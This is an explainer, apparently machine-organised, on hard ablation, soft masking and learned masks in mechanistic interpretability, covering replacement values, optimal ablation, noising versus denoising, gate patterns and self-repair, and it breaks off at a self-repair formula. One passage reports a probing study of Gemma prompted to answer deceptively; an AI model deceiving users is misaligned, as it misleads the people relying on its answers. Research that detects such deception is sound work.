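# Hard ablation, soft masking and learned masks as tests of which model components matter

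## What is being tested, and what does each method change?

Hard ablation, soft masking and learned masks are techniques for finding out which parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks. In all three, a researcher alters the output of some part of the network while it runs and measures how much the behaviour changes. A *component* is any part that can be altered separately, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron or the connection between two of them. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as completing one kind of sentence correctly.

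Hard ablation switches a component off entirely. Soft masking turns it down by some fraction. A learned mask uses gradient descent to choose the components. Gradient descent is the same procedure that trains the network, and it adjusts numbers in small steps to lower an error score.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token's position as the *residual stream*, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers pass their results to later layers through this stream, which does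 no processing itself.

A layer contains two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each token up to and including the current one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It passes the vector through many neurons, which are simple units with a nonlinear response, and adds the output to the stream. Much of the work described below uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a *logit*, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

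Heads and MLP blocks all add to one shared sum, the residual stream, so a researcher can change one term without changing the others at that point. The later layers then run on the altered stream. The effect of changing a component therefore includes both the change in its direct contribution to the logits and any changes this causes in later layers.

### Why activity does not show dependence

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Observing is simpler, and researchers can learn a good deal from it. In probing, a common observational technique, a researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from the network's activations, which are the values its components output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,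 2026), probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations.

A successful probe shows that the activations and the property vary together, but not that the model uses this connection. A component may carry information that no later layer uses, or it may respond to an input feature that drives the behaviour through other components. For example, if a head is active whenever a name occurs twice in a sentence, its activity will perfectly match the cases in which the model has to avoid the repeated name, even if different heads do the avoiding. In addition, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy while relying on different directions in the activations, so accuracy alone cannot identify which direction the model uses, if it uses any of them.

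Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe detects and what a model's answer depends on. Their probe separated true statements from false ones in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was prompted to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The probe-only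 features therefore still had more effect than random ones, and on held-out statements the difference was smaller, at 12 per cent for features high on both lists and 8.5 for probe-only features. The result also comes from one layer of one model. Still, it is evidence against treating a probe as a guide to what the answer depends on.

How well a probe can recover information from activations and how much those activations affect the prediction can differ in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped predictions even though probes recovered little. The paper also cautions that interventions identify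 what influences an answer, but not whether it carries information about the task or passes on some intermediate signal, a limit that also applies to ablation and masking.

### One formula for three methods

All three methods apply the same operation to a component:

**new output = m × (own output) + (1 − m) × (reference value)**

Here m is a number from 0 to 1, and the *reference value* is what the researcher substitutes for the removed part, such as zero, an average or the component's value on another input. At m = 1 the component keeps its own output, and at m = 0 the reference value replaces it. At m = 0.25 the result is a quarter of the component's output plus three quarters of the reference value. The *mask* is the list of these numbers, one per component, and a *gate* is an entry that can take any value between 0 and 1.

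Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, write the operation in this form, with the value from a second input as the reference. They define a component's "own output" as what it computes in the altered run, from inputs that other interventions may already have changed. The output of a component with m = 1 can therefore differ from its output in the original run, even though the component itself is left alone.

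In *hard ablation*, the researcher sets m to 0 for chosen components and leaves it at 1 for the rest. A component's importance is then the gap in the model's performance with and without it, as Li and Janson (2024) define it in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. *Soft masking* allows any m from 0 to 1. For a *learned mask*, gradient descent finds the values of m while the model's weights stay fixed, usually in a way that favors keeping few components.

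These categories overlap. A mask is both soft and learned if gradient descent fits its gates and they can end up anywhere between 0 and 1. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of mask to Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It multiplies the output of each attention head by one trainable gate, which is equivalent to the formula with a reference value of zero. If a researcher sets a gate to 0.5 by hand, the mask is soft but not learned. A learned mask can also end up hard, if training drives every entry to 0 or 1.

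### The standard test case and its measures

To tell whether a behaviour has changed, we need a specific behaviour and a number that measures it. The usual choice of behaviour is *indirect object identification* (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The task has a simple solution, which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

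Small models do this well, and it is easy to write a *counterfactual input*, a prompt that matches the original except for the detail that decides the answer. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer changes to "John". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) include IOI in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, as one of the most studied tasks in the field. They also warn that repeatedly studying the same tasks can produce methods tuned to a narrow range of cases, so two of their four tasks are less familiar.

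The most common measure is the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here logit("Mary") − logit("John"). Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", because the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with the logit difference. The measure ignores components that raise both names' scores equally, such as those that only establish that some name comes next. In their practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust it more than other measures when the measures disagree. However, damage that only lowers the score of "John" looks like an improvement, because it increases the difference.

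The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the model's whole output before and after the change:

**KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × log[P(t) / Q(t)]**

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, where P(t) is the full model's probability for that token and Q(t) is the altered model's. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, whether the change helps or hurts the right answer. The drawback is that KL divergence also reflects shifts among tokens that have nothing to do with Mary or John.

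### Circuits, necessity and sufficiency

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components claimed to carry out a task. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. *Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model when everything else is ablated, and researchers measure it in several ways. Wang and colleagues used the absolute gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the full model's. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87 per cent. They ablated only the other attention heads and left all the MLP blocks running, so the figure does not show that the 26 heads could do the task alone.

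Mueller and colleagues use a ratio instead:

**faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)**

Each term is a logit difference, and "empty" stands for the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty one. The ratio can rise above 1 if the circuit omits components that work against the right answer. Whether that is good depends on which of two aims, distinguished by Mueller and colleagues, a study has: finding the components that help performance, or finding all those that affect it in either direction. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures faithfulness by KL divergence and task accuracy, so percentages from different studies cannot always be compared directly.

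These methods test two causal claims. A set of components is *necessary* if removing it destroys the behaviour, and *sufficient* if keeping only that set preserves the behaviour. Neither implies the other. If a later component works only when it receives signals from two earlier ones, each of the two is necessary but neither is sufficient. If either signal is enough, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

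Two kinds of experiment correspond roughly to these claims. *Noising* removes components from an intact run, typically by inserting their values from a counterfactual input, to find which removals break the behaviour. *Denoising* starts from a run in which the components were removed, such as a run on the counterfactual input, and restores some of them to find which ones bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda connect noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency, but a component that is sufficient to *restore* a behaviour may not be sufficient to preserve it when kept alone. In their made-up example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's saved output brings "Prize" back because that output was computed with the head intact, but keeping only the neuron would not preserve the prediction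 because the neuron needs the head's output as input.

### A toy model with a known answer

In a real network nobody knows beforehand which components matter, and this makes it difficult to tell whether a method has gone wrong. A small invented model avoids the difficulty. It has five components, a, b, c, d and e, each of which outputs 1, and they combine into a logit difference L on a single prompt:

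**L = 2c + min(1, a + b) + 3d − 3e**

With every component intact, L = 2 + 1 + 3 − 3 = 3. Component c adds 2 regardless of the others. Components a and b are a *redundant pair* because either one alone brings the term min(1, a + b) to its maximum of 1. Chen and colleagues call this arrangement an OR gate and a plain sum an ADDER gate ("gate" as in electronic logic, not a mask entry). Components d and e are a *cancelling pair*. They have the two largest coefficients in the formula, but their contributions sum to zero.

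Both patterns have less tidy counterparts in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over copying the right name when the usual heads are knocked out, and "negative" heads that lower the right name's score while others raise it. Unlike a transformer, the toy model has no depth. None of its components takes another's output as input, so changing one never alters what another computes.

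## What should stand in for a component that is switched off?

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every hard ablation needs a reference value. Five choices are common, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same component.

### Zero, mean, resample and counterfactual ablation

*Zero ablation* replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros and needs no data. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so writing zeros has the same effect as deleting the component, and tests how the rest of the network behaves without it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses this equivalence to cut GPT-2 small into smaller models for single tasks.

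Setting a component's output to zero may give the later layers a very unusual value. If part of a head's output ranges from 4 to 6 on real text, zero is further from normal than anything the head produces. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Li and Janson describe an exception for networks trained with dropout, which sets random parts of the network to zero during training. These networks learn to treat zero as a missing signal. However, dropout also encourages many components to share the same computation, which makes a behaviour harder to locate.

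*Mean ablation* inserts the component's average output over a sample of inputs, and the choice of sample matters. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts from the task, separately for each token position. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three names, none repeated, and no right answer. Because an average keeps whatever is constant across the sample and removes what varies, mean ablation tests whether the variation in a component's output matters.

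Suppose that c in the toy model outputs 1 on every prompt of the task. Its mean is then 1, so mean ablation leaves L at 3. Zero ablation gives L = 0 + 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, a drop of 2. Both results are correct because c adds 2 to L on every prompt but does nothing to distinguish one prompt from another. If the researcher averages over a wider range of text, and c outputs 0 on half of it, the mean is 0.5 and mean ablation lowers L to 2.

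*Resample ablation* replaces the component's value with its value on another input, drawn at random from the same task. It needs only a second input for each run and tests whether it matters which input the component received. Unlike an average, the inserted value is one that the component produces. Resampling has no effect on a component whose value never varies. Its drawback is that two random inputs may differ in many irrelevant ways. Li and Janson's IOI prompts come from several sentence templates, so two of them can differ at nearly every token, and resampling does a lot of damage. It does much less damage on *Greater-Than*, which uses a single template. In that task, the model completes sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year.

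*Counterfactual ablation* instead uses the component's value from a matched prompt. For IOI, the usual match is the same sentence with three different names. Everything the two prompts share stays in place, so the experiment isolates the detail that differs. Mueller and colleagues use this method for all their evaluations and note that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent". If it replaces one name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

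Someone has to write these pairs so that their tokens line up. Li and Janson's example is "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one place, so most positions receive a value computed for a different word. A matched prompt also resembles the original, so the inserted value can still carry useful information about it. Many papers call both methods "resample ablation", so readers can't tell from the name alone how closely the two inputs match.

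### Deletion and spoofing

A replacement can harm the model in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input that the component passed to later layers. *Spoofing* is the insertion of misleading information. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other components' outputs and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

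Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. On the first input, it gives the first label a probability of 1. If the component's information disappears, a sensible model should give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from the original output is log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher inserts the component's value from the second input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. The component carries the same information in both cases, but the second measurement mostly reflects the misleading value that was inserted.

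Researchers often describe this problem as pushing the model "out of distribution", meaning into states that real inputs do not produce. Li and Janson consider this description too loose, because the components of a network depend so closely on one another that almost any change to one creates an unseen combination, and many such changes are harmless. Spoofing can also happen with an ordinary value, as in the classifier.

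### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson want to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. If two replacements both carry no information about the current input but one does more damage, the extra damage cannot come from lost information. They conclude that a component's importance should be the damage done by the least harmful input-independent replacement.

*Optimal ablation* replaces the component's output with a constant trained to be that replacement. Let M(X) be the full model's output on input X, and M(X, r) its output when the researcher fixes the component at r. The average damage from r is

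**g(r) = average over X of KL(M(X) ‖ M(X, r))**

The optimal constant, r_opt, is the r that minimizes g(r). Li and Janson call the average damage from an ablation its *ablation loss gap*, so the optimal gap is g(r_opt).

The proof that no other input-independent replacement has a smaller gap is short. Let R be any replacement chosen independently of X. It may be fixed, as in zero and mean ablation, or random, as in resample ablation. Independence means that we can hold R at one value r, average over X to get g(r), and then average over all the values that R can take:

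**gap for R = average of g(R) ≥ g(r_opt)**

The inequality holds because g(r_opt) is the minimum of g, and an average of g's values cannot be lower than that. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on X.

No formula gives r_opt, so Li and Janson approximate it by starting from the component's mean and improving it by gradient descent on prompts from the task. They also restrict each head's constant to the directions in which that head can write, so the constant cannot send a signal that the head could not. If the later layers respond linearly and the loss is squared distance, the mean is already optimal under mild conditions. Transformers are highly nonlinear, so a trained constant may do better.

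Some spoofing can remain. If every possible value of a component signals some definite input, no constant is neutral.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small in turn on IOI and compared the gaps with those from counterfactual ablation. They regard counterfactual ablation as the best earlier method for isolating deletion when good pairs exist. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods rank the components identically by importance, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

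| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean over the task | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Mean over counterfactual inputs | 0.833 | 31.7% | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |

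The proof guarantees that the optimal gap is no larger than the zero, mean or resample gap, apart from errors in training. The experiment measures the difference. For the median component, a better constant removes about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of this excess damage to spoofing.

The choice of replacement also changes which components look important. Zero ablation agrees least with the counterfactual ranking, while mean and resample ablation agree with it almost equally. Optimal ablation agrees most, although it uses no matched prompts. This is good evidence that optimal and counterfactual ablation measure something similar, but it does not show that either ranking is correct, because counterfactual ablation is not a known ground truth.

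The last column complicates the agreement. The optimal gap is 88.9 per cent of the counterfactual gap for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. The two methods must therefore disagree sharply about a minority of components, which have the largest counterfactual gaps.

### Is the least damage the right baseline?

The proof shows that optimal ablation does the least damage, but whether this is the right measure of importance depends on the question. The argument is strong if a researcher wants to know how much the model relies on a component for information about the input, because damage that another uninformative constant avoids is not caused by losing information. But optimal ablation can miss whether the model needs the component at all. Component c in the toy model always outputs 1, so 1 is an optimal constant for it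 and the gap is zero, even though deleting c would do damage equal to two thirds of L.

The trained constant may also help the model in ways the component never did. Suppose a researcher keeps only c in the toy model and trains constants for the other four components. One solution sets a, b and e to 0 and d to 1/3, which gives L = 2 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 3, the full model's value. In the intact model, a and b supply the 1 in this sum, and d and e cancel. Here d supplies it alone, so a perfect score does not mean the constants have preserved how the model reaches its answer.

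Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for a task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a complex task, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, so the model has at least some spare mechanisms for IOI itself.

Li and Janson defend their method using circuits that researchers worked out by hand. They used their own search algorithm to look for better circuits of the same size or smaller. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit had a gap 29 per cent lower than the manual circuit's. Under the other methods, the search found circuits with gaps 84 to 85 per cent lower. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits rest on a thorough understanding of the model, so a measure is more believable if they are nearly optimal under it.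 This is reasonable support, but it assumes that the manual circuits are close to right, which is part of what an ablation is supposed to test.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested circuits on the prompts that the model gets wrong. If a circuit explains the model's behaviour, it should make the same mistakes. Under optimal ablation, the 26-head IOI circuit reproduced 10.0 per cent of GPT-2 small's errors, compared with 15.2 per cent under mean ablation and 40.6 per cent when the replacement values came from individual three-name prompts. Under both optimal and mean ablation, the circuit matched over 99 per cent of the model's correct answers. Zhang and colleagues trained the constants for optimal ablation to match the model's whole output, including its errors, but the model erred on fewer than 1 in 100 prompts, so errors had little influence on the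 average.

These figures suggest that the least damaging constants can make a circuit perform the task better than the model it is meant to explain. But the evidence is mixed. The three-name prompts also reduced agreement on correct answers to 91.2 per cent, and since there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that makes more mistakes of any kind will match more of the model's errors. On a second task, completing the documentation of a Python function, the manual circuit reproduced more of the model's errors under optimal ablation than under either alternative.

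Fitting constants also takes more computation than using zeros or means. Zero ablation needs no preparation, and a mean takes one pass over a sample, but Zhang and colleagues needed 10,725 training updates to fit the constants for the manual IOI circuit. The best constants depend on which other components the researcher has ablated, so they must be fitted again for each new circuit. Mueller and colleagues found that the running time becomes impractical as models grow. They trained constants once and used them to search for circuits. These circuits scored about as well as those found with mean ablation and worse than those found with counterfactual ablation. As they note, their test also used counterfactual ablation and so favoured circuits found that way.

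### How the choice changes the scores of published circuits

The replacement value is one of several details that can change a result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any test of a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what value to insert
- at which token positions to insert it
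- whether to use noising or denoising
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same set of choices.

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had obtained their figure of 87 per cent by mean-ablating the heads outside the circuit, at specific token positions. The median score rose well above 100 per cent when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, which matches how the circuit was originally described. Replacing activations with values from individual three-name prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with means, but the difference was statistically significant only for heads. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores further.

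A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Taking the ratio for each prompt first and then averaging gives a much higher figure. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent, while the average of the ratios, 75 and 200 per cent, is 137.5 per cent. Scores on individual IOI prompts varied so widely that the average could be good even if the circuit behaved quite unlike the model on many prompts.

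Another of their cases shows spoofing. Pythia 2.8B, a language model, can name which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Replacing every component with its mean leaves the model right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. Replacing every component with its value for an athlete from a different sport leaves it right 0 per cent of the time, because the inserted values point to a wrong answer. The published circuit also scored 0 per cent when the components outside it took their values from such prompts, and much higher when they took their means. Miller and colleagues add that the original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not a complete circuit, so this result does not refute them.

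Miller and colleagues conclude from such cases that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer built by Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a network's weights. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. As with c in the toy model, setting this connection to zero changes the output, but replacing its value with the one from another input does not. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

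This affected an earlier comparison of three algorithms that search for circuits. The researchers had defined the correct circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms used replacement values from other inputs, and all three appeared to fall short. Miller and colleagues adapted the algorithms to ablate connections and scored them against the circuit defined with the same replacement values. All three then recovered it perfectly.

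The same reasoning applies to IOI. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if the only question is which name it picks. The claim is convincing for choices like this, which change what the circuit has to do, but less so for the order of averaging or the number of prompts used to compute a mean, which also changed the IOI score. Those choices affect how well a number summarises the circuit's behaviour, but don't change the task.

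Later studies report similar sensitivity in other models. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only a circuit and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33 per cent of cases when the replacements were zeros, and in 3 per cent when they were values from a different input. The higher figure is misleading, because zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes the components that oppose the answer. In the toy model, keeping only c and d and zeroing the rest gives L = 2 + 3 = 5, above the full model's 3, because e no longer subtracts anything.

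*Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits using counterfactual values and then tested some of them using means instead. On the Python documentation task, accuracy fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but was still 0.92 for one in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper suggests that the choice of replacement matters more when the circuit is small and the researcher has to replace most of the network.

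A study's main finding can depend on the replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the range of inputs used to find them. With resample ablation, they had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model. With mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it vanished and reversed in two of them. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the inserted values rather than from real specialisation in the circuits.

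## What does removing components one at a time miss?

The simplest ablation experiment removes one component, measures the change, puts the component back and moves on to the next. On the toy model, L = 2c + min(1, a + b) + 3d − 3e, zero ablation gives these results:

| Removed | L | Change from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | −2 |
| d | 0 | −3 |
| e | 6 | +3 |
| a | 3 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 0 |
| a and b | 2 | −1 |
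| d and e | 3 | 0 |

When components are removed one at a time, d and e have the largest effects, followed by c, while a and b have none. Removing them in pairs partly reverses this order, because removing both a and b lowers performance by 1, while removing both d and e leaves it unchanged.

Whether a component is necessary depends on what counts as destroying the behaviour. Component c is necessary for keeping the full margin of 3, but not for scoring the right name above the wrong one, because L stays positive without it. Removing d reduces L to 0, a tie between the names, so d is necessary by either standard, but only while e is present. The pair of d and e is unnecessary, even though it contains a necessary component. Removing e increases L, so e isn't necessary for choosing the right name, but it affects L as strongly as d does.

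The zeros for a and b show only that the model can lose either one while it keeps the other, not that it can lose both. Removing both still leaves the right name ahead, but that is because c is still there. Removing c alone leaves L at 1, and removing a and b as well brings it to 0.

The number of possible combinations doubles with each added component, so researchers usually test groups that they already suspect of doing the same job. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested such groups in models that answer questions about images, using images that conflict with what the models already know. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads that promote the answer from prior knowledge flipped many predictions, and in 85.5 per cent of these cases no single-head ablation was enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3 per cent, and one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect. But these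 heads were not interchangeable. Ablating one still reduced the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, which was often too little to flip the answer, so counting flipped answers missed these contributions.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues use their OR and ADDER gates to describe how several components jointly affect a later one. They work with *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Suppose senders A1 and A2 both feed a receiver B, which affects the output. As with a and b in the toy model, one active sender is enough in an OR gate, while each sender adds its own share in an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues also define an **AND gate**, in which B has an effect only if both senders are active.

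Noising and denoising find different gates because they start from opposite states. A greedy search tests edges one at a time and discards an edge if changing it makes little difference. Noising starts with both senders, A1 and A2, active. In an AND gate, switching off either one alone stops B, so the search keeps both edges. In an OR gate, switching off A1 does nothing because A2 is enough, so the search permanently discards A1's edge. Switching off A2 then stops B, so the search keeps A2's edge. It finds only one of the two edges, and which one it finds depends on the order of testing.

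Denoising starts with both senders switched off. In an OR gate, restoring either sender activates B, so the search finds both. In an AND gate, restoring A1 alone does nothing, so the search excludes A1 from the circuit and leaves it restored. Restoring A2 then activates B, so the circuit contains only A2. Noising and denoising both find every edge of an ADDER gate, because each sender changes B regardless of the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the same asymmetry for components that work in series, where noising finds every component and denoising finds only the one that produces the output.

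*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) expresses the difference as an equation:

**noising effect = denoising effect + interaction**

A component's interaction is how much the rest of the model changes its effect. In the toy model, removing a from the intact model has an effect of 0, while restoring a to a model with everything removed has an effect of 1, so its interaction is 0 − 1 = −1. For c, both effects are 2, so the interaction is zero. Removing and restoring can therefore rank the same components differently even when both measurements are correct.

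### Why gradient estimates miss redundant edges

Testing edges separately takes many runs of the model. *Linear estimation* approximates their effects from gradients, which show how quickly the output changes as each activation changes. Chen and colleagues use edge attribution patching (EAP) as their example. For noising, the estimate is

**effect of edge i ≈ (replacement − original) × slope of the output at the original value**

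Linear estimation computes the slopes for all edges in one calculation, with every other edge intact. In the toy model, a + b = 2, and min(1, a + b) stops rising at 1. A small change in a leaves the term at 1, so the slope is 0 and the estimated effect is (0 − 1) × 0 = 0. The same is true of b. A greedy search would remove a and then detect b's effect, but linear estimation misses both because it never recalculates b's effect without a.

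Under denoising, the slopes come from the run where a and b are both 0. Raising either one now raises the term, so each has a slope and an estimate of 1. The estimates fail on AND gates instead, because a small change in one sender has no effect while the other is off.

### How three search methods handle the gates

A circuit found by noising can be faithful and still leave out part of the mechanism. Chen and colleagues also measure *completeness*, which is how much the model's performance drops when they remove only the circuit. They argue that the smallest fully faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, because removing one edge disables an AND gate.

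They compare linear estimation with greedy search, represented by an algorithm called ACDC, and with learned masks, represented by Edge Pruning. Their analysis predicts that each method finds the following edges:

| Procedure | Method | AND | OR | ADDER | Faithful? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Greedy search | All | Some | All | Yes | No |
| Noising | Linear estimation | All | None | All | No | No |
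| Noising | Learned mask | All | Some | All | Yes | No |
| Denoising | Greedy search | Some | All | All | No | Yes |
| Denoising | Linear estimation | None | All | All | No | No |
| Denoising | Learned mask | Some | All | All | No | Yes |

Under noising, a learned mask keeps only one of the edges into an OR gate. Matching the full model requires one of these edges, but a second wouldn't improve the match, and training favors masks with fewer edges. The mask's starting values determine which edge remains. Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions for two senders in a one-layer transformer they built by hand, whose OR gate computes min(1, a + b).

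They then looked for the gates in GPT-2 small on IOI. They labelled edges as AND if only noising found them, OR if only denoising found them, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same receiver and measured the receiver's remaining effect by KL divergence:

| Label | Both edges kept | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.00 |
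| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0.00 |

The pattern fits the definitions closely, partly because the labels already depend on how much single removals and restorations matter. The edges also made sense given what the heads do. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, and AND gates combined heads with different functions.

### Combining noising and denoising

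Chen and colleagues run both procedures because each finds what the other tends to miss. In the greedy search, they add the two changes in KL divergence and keep an edge if the total is large enough. For learned masks, they train one mask with each procedure and average the two masks, because the gradients can interfere when training on both objectives at once.

Circuits found with both noising and denoising were more complete than those found with noising alone, since removing them lowered the model's IOI accuracy further. With 1,000-edge circuits removed, accuracy was 0.40 for noising alone and 0.33 for both procedures with ACDC, 0.39 and 0.26 with EAP, and 0.32 and 0.26 with Edge Pruning. Denoising alone gave 0.34, 0.29 and 0.27 respectively, so it accounted for most of the gain, but its circuits were less faithful than those from noising. The combined circuits were about as faithful as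 the noising circuits overall, and clearly more faithful for EAP, which misses every OR edge under noising.

Combining the procedures also made the results more consistent across runs. Chen and colleagues ran the searches 30 times with different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between each pair of circuits. For IOI circuits with 5,000 edges, the average count fell by about 510 for Edge Pruning and 127 for ACDC, but by only 15 for EAP. This supports their explanation that greedy searches and masks pick somewhat arbitrarily among redundant edges.

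The labels depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these are mislabeled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore use circuits of equal size.

Components d and e do not fit any of the three gates. Both procedures detect them, so Chen and colleagues' rule would label them ADDER. But removing both edges of an ADDER gate should do more damage than removing one, while removing both d and e does none. Their interaction is also zero. Removing d from the intact model subtracts 3, and restoring it to an empty one adds 3. Comparing noising with denoising therefore does not reveal that d and e cancel. A researcher can see this only by considering the signs of their effects or removing them together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify some other patterns,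 such as an XOR gate, which is active when exactly one sender is.

### Self-repair

Later components in a transformer, unlike those in the toy model, can offset an ablation by changing their outputs. Researchers call this *self-repair*. The earliest known case is the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this backup behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared a layer's *direct effect*, which is what it adds straight to the answer's logit, with the *total effect* of ablating it and letting later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation may also break later computations. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed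 more, and late MLP blocks that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause of backup behaviour.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

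**self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect**

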